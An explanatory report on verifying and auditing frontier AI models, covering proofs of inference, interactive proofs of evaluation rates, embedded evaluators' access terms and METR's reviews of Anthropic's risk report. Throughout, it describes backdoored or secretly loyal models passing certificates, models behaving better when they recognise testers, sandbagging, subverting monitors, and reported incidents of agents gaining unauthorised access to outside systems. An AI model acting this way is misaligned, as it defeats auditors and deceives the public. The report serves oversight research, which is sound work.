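Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, but a service doesn't have to prove every answer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme in which the operator first hands over signed hashes of evidence for everything it ran. The verifier then picks a random part of that evidence to recheck in a secure environment. By the rule of three, 300 random checks would probably expose a service that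 took 1 per cent of its answers from another model. At Sable's price, those checks would cost about $19.

Exact proofs also require a change to the model. Models normally run on rounded decimal numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which they are added, so Solberg replaces the decimals with whole numbers. The converted Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. An auditor who tested the original has therefore tested a slightly different model from the one in the proof, so it is safest to audit the converted version.

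Even a perfect proof does not show whether the model is safe. If a developer committed to a model with a backdoor, every proof would be valid, including the proof for an answer given while the backdoor was active. *Auditor in a box* notes that an enclave's hardware can likewise establish which program is running, but not that the model will behave as expected. The commitment also covers only the weights, so a change to the service's filters or tools could make an audited model more dangerous without invalidating any proof.

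### Checking a developer's test with fewer evaluations

A developer can also prove how often its model behaves in a certain way on a given set of inputs. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) study how an auditor can verify this frequency while leaving most of the work to the developer.

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of prompts, and the auditor wants to reject the claim if the true rate is 3 per cent. The gap between the two rates, *g*, is 0.01. An auditor working alone has to measure the rate to within about *g*. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so this takes on the order of 1/*g*² evaluations, or 10,000 if we ignore constants. With only 100 prompts, the auditor would expect two harmful answers if the claim were true and three if it were false, a difference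 too small to rely on.

With the developer's help, the auditor needs on the order of 1/*g* evaluations, or 100:

1. The auditor draws 10,000 prompts at random and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them and returns a list that marks each answer as harmful or harmless.
3. The auditor checks that about 200 answers on the list are marked harmful, as claimed.
4. The auditor picks 100 entries at random, evaluates those answers independently and rejects the claim if any mark is wrong.

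If the true rate is 3 per cent, about 300 of the answers are harmful. To show only 200, the developer has to mark about 100 of them as harmless, which makes one entry in 100 false. Finding a single false entry is enough, so the auditor no longer has to measure a small difference between two rates. The auditor has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry in 100 checks, and a 95 per cent chance in 300. The developer has to send the complete list before it learns which entries the auditor will check, because otherwise it could falsify only the entries that won't be checked.

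Couteau and colleagues treat this simple procedure as a baseline and design others that need about as many evaluations but exchange less data. They also prove that no method can use fundamentally fewer evaluations, since the auditor always needs on the order of 1/*g* and the two sides together on the order of 1/*g*².

This method reduces the number of evaluations, which may require expensive human judgement, but not always the number of prompts the auditor must collect. If the prompts have to come from real users, the auditor still needs about 10,000. If a public program generates them, the auditor has to generate only the 100 it checks. A lottery draw held once the developer can no longer change the model can select the full set, and any number of auditors can then reuse the developer's work.

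The certified rate applies to generated prompts, and the procedure doesn't measure how far these differ from real ones. If the two differ by 5 per cent in total variation distance, a model with a certified rate of 2 per cent could have a rate of up to 7 per cent in real use, before allowing for error in the certificate itself.

The two sides also have to agree on what counts as harmful. If honest graders disagree about a share *κ* of the answers, a more elaborate procedure still works as long as *g* is more than 2*κ*. With *g* at 0.01 and disagreement on 0.4 per cent of answers, the auditor needs on the order of 2,500 evaluations and the developer 250,000. If disagreement rises to 0.5 per cent, the guarantee no longer holds. Human judgements of harm are rarely that consistent, so the method is better suited to questions with clear answers or to larger gaps.

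Finally, the guarantee holds only if the model stays the same throughout. A developer who could change it after seeing the prompts might train it to do well on them. The developer could rule this out by committing to the weights beforehand and proving that those weights produced the answers. Even then, the certificate would describe only an average. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal model could receive a valid certificate for a low rate of harmful answers, because ordinary prompts would hardly ever trigger the loyalty.

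## What access outside auditors receive and how to read their reports

Most secure systems for studying a model without copying its weights are still being tested. An outside auditor's access depends on what the law requires and what the developer agrees to, and both changed quickly in the second half of 2026.

### Laws and official commitments

The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to giving adequate access to the teams that evaluate their most powerful models. This includes, where appropriate, activations, gradients, token scores and chains of thought, as well as the model version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator can cite this commitment when asking for gradients, but the developer can reply that they aren't appropriate. For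 independent researchers who test a model after its release, the Code lists chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, but not activations or gradients.

Illinois adopted the first U.S. state law requiring large frontier AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year. It became law in July 2026 and the audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

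Until then, American audits depend mainly on promises. In September 2026, several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one of them as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A company could keep a promise worded this way while giving its auditor very little access.

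### The case for working inside the company

Amodei promised more than this on 12 September 2026. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged the same for his company. People who work on these terms are called embedded evaluators.

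Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a model's final checkpoint (the last version saved in training), shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind a recent incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

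For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, more direct access to private information than earlier evaluators had received. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust. The opportunity depends on permissions and monitoring, which an auditor cannot determine from a model's weights or answers.

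*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the governance research group GovAI, recommends that evaluators start with how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommends that assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. The paper argues that a developer can protect its secrets better when evaluators work on the developer's own systems. The concern is real, since METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

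Anthropic began to carry out its pledge on 15 October, with a team from METR. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members work on company hardware with nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis. Anthropic has also engaged the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

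### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, focused on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. Each assessor gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for its assessment, which may include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The table gives the terms for three of the four, as Mowshowitz quotes them.

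| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Model internals, which its staff analyse with Goodfire's own platform |
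| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Answers from the run's checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, records of flagged misbehaviour |

The fourth, Transluce, is a non-profit laboratory that has studied how models adapt to the person they are talking to.

Under this agreement, METR has mostly outside-the-box access and can query many saved versions of a model. It is free to choose its own priorities and experiments within the selected run. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

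OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman pledged in September and notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention that pledge. Some former OpenAI safety researchers also find the conditions unacceptable. The objection seems right based on the wording. An employee on a risk team can follow a lead from one training run to another, whereas METR's first assessment covers a single run that it and OpenAI agreed on. That assessment can still produce good evidence about the run it covers.

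### Who controls the text

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo Research may publish what it learned from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

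Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people. He thinks giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing.

Amodei's original proposal let Anthropic redact information that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any such right in a first proposal reveals the company's real intentions. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic does need to withhold some information, such as details that would help an attacker. Readers need to know whether the auditor is allowed to say that something is missing and how much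 depended on it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy. It also asks that evaluators have full editorial control, direct access to the developer's board, and funding that lets them feel safe publishing bad news. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

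Even with good terms, evaluators may grow too close to the people they are judging. Edwards calls giving evaluators desks alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. The companies also give METR access and let it use their models for free.

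METR's record counts against the simplest version of this charge. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR has also published accounts of weaknesses that its staff found in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems. Gyges's point about authority still stands, however, because an AI company, unlike a bank, can dismiss the people who examine it.

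### Reading a developer's transcripts

In October 2026, METR proposed its own plan for telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of AI. The alignment assessments it proposes rely mainly on a developer's internal transcripts and on access to checkpoints. METR's agreement with OpenAI includes both.

Transcripts show what models did in training, in tests and in everyday work at the company. An auditor who finds a transcript of a model disabling a monitor can report it without a theory of the model's internals. Transcripts of everyday work also avoid some of the problems with tests. Transluce found in August that models behaved differently on the same tasks depending on whom they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI laboratories. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that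 older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they recognised the person, but that newer models' reasoning no longer does. An embedded evaluator who types questions from a company account might therefore see better behaviour than the public does.

An auditor with access to checkpoints can narrow down when a model picked up a habit. If the habit appears in the seventh of ten checkpoints but not in the sixth, the training between them probably caused it, and the auditor knows which data to read. The auditor can also ask every checkpoint the same question, which isn't possible with only a transcript.

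The weak point of a transcript review is that the collection of transcripts may be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such case, in a search for tests in which Claude had mistakenly been connected to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million (2 per cent), which Claude reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

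The four known incidents were a small test of the method. The scan found all four, which is encouraging, but at 95 per cent confidence the true detection rate could still be as low as 47 per cent. Anthropic also knew what these four incidents looked like, so the scan may be worse at finding other kinds.

Transcripts also cover only situations that have already occurred. Steinhardt objects to relying on samples of past conversations because they don't let anyone anticipate new problems. For example, a loyalty triggered only by mention of a particular politician wouldn't show up in transcripts until somebody mentioned that politician. Transcripts also leave out any reasoning the model didn't write down, and they miss more of it as models learn to do more without writing.

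### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks from its models as they stood on 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the report calls "Model 2". Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

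The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely.
- If a model is misaligned only in certain contexts, safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe.

The second of these is the hardest kind of claim to establish, since it is about the absence of something hidden. Anthropic supports it with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if their errors are independent. Four independent arguments that each cut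 the odds by a factor of three would together cut them by a factor of 81. But if models can hide their aims from tests, both the experience with earlier models and the latest test results could be wrong for the same reason. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

METR's assessment came out on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight. They ran no tests on the models and worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, under terms that predated the employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change any of its conclusions.

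Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. They based this mainly on the models' limited covert abilities and gave little weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last admission limits how much a reader should learn from the verdict. Suppose such a review would conclude "low" in 90 per cent of cases where the risk is low and 60 per cent of cases where it is high. A reader who initially put the chance of high risk at 10 per cent should lower it only to about 7 per cent. METR gave no such figures, but if a method often misses a problem, a "low" verdict can't justify a much larger reduction than this.

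An argument from limited capabilities also may no longer hold once models become more capable. Anthropic had released more capable models by the time the review appeared, and it warned in its own report that the relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. Applying the October verdict to those models requires new capability measurements that allow for sandbagging.

The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the safeguards and unable to know it.

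In November, METR reviewed another part of the same report on different terms:

| | Misalignment review, October | Automated research review, November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal report | The internal report and extensive other private data |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Veto and redaction | Redaction of private information |
| Verdict on catastrophic risk | Low, mainly because capabilities were limited | Low |
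| Main reservation | The methods might miss a higher risk | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

When METR wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it also had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR used that right in a companion assessment of how fast AI research was speeding up at Anthropic, disclosing that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore know which central part of that assessment they have to take on trust.

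The two reviews show that an auditor can have much more access and still publish less of the evidence. Because they deal with different risks, we can't tell from comparing them whether deeper access caused the sharper disagreement in November.

### Access is not evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, asks how to make sure evaluations produce useful results now that developers have promised to let evaluators in. Access gives an auditor the opportunity to collect evidence. To do so, the auditor also needs a precise claim to test and a method that would give a different result if the claim were false.

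*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't usually make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore considers talk of "auditing" and "verifying" premature, and wants the evidence itself to be public so that researchers can develop standards. An embedded evaluator who reports only a conclusion asks readers to rely on the evaluator's private judgement in a field where experts have not agreed how to judge.

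Apollo Research, which wants more access, shares part of this worry. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings. Its remedy is to have developers state claims that evaluators then try to verify or refute. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four, all about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the means by which its developers align and control it. Each calls for different evidence:

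| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, reward rules and transcripts from the run |
| Strong tests suggest the model has no propensity for it | Tests that have brought out planted subversion in other models |
| The model never attempted it during internal use | A complete set of internal transcripts, and a search with a known detection rate |
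| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Planted examples, and a check on how much the model can do without writing |

The claim about internal use contains the word "never", but it is easier to check than a claim about every possible input, because the record of what a model did last month is long but finite and an auditor can search all of it. That record covers only past behaviour, so it gives little evidence about what the model will do next month. White-box access would help most with the claims about propensity and detection, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, or may reason, without writing anything down.

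The argument about evidence doesn't count against wider access, because without the training data nobody outside can check the claim about rewards. The AI Evaluator Forum also treats embedded evaluators as an addition to public transparency and broader access for independent researchers. A small team under a confidentiality agreement will miss things, and other researchers can't correct its mistakes if they never see the material.

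### Questions to ask of an audit report

These questions are in order, because the answer to each affects how to read what follows.

1. Which version of the model did the auditor examine, and on what date? The answer should include the filters, tools and instructions around the model. METR's October review covers models from July, so it can't vouch for anything that Anthropic released afterwards.

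2. Is the claim about what the model can do, how often it does something, why it does it, or what it never does? A phrase such as "the risk is low" usually combines several of these. The reader should find out which one carries most of the weight. For the October review, it was a claim about what the models could not do, so the next thing to ask is how hard anyone had tried to get them to do it.

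3. What access did the auditor have, and what did they do with it? Reading a company's report, querying the finished model, searching its transcripts and running experiments on its activations are very different activities, and all of them can appear under the word "audit". An auditor who had the weights but used only queries has the evidence of a black-box audit.

4. Has the same method found known planted cases? The report should give the detection rate, the number of trials and the way in which researchers planted the behaviour. If nobody has tried the method on planted cases, the reader has no basis for putting a number on the reassurance.

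5. How often does the method raise a false alarm on harmless models or transcripts? Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether twelve suspicious transcripts out of 1,000 mean anything.

6. What did the developer withhold, and from whom? If it withheld something from the auditor, the conclusion itself may be wrong. If the auditor saw the material and readers did not, the conclusion may be sound but outsiders can't check it. A good report names both kinds of gap and explains which findings depend on them.

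7. Who could have changed the text or stopped its publication? Under a veto, even an honest review may belong to a biased sample. If a developer commissioned ten reviews and blocked the four worst, the public would see six favourable ones, each accurate in what it reported. It therefore helps to know how many reviews the auditor completed for that developer, and how many of them appeared.
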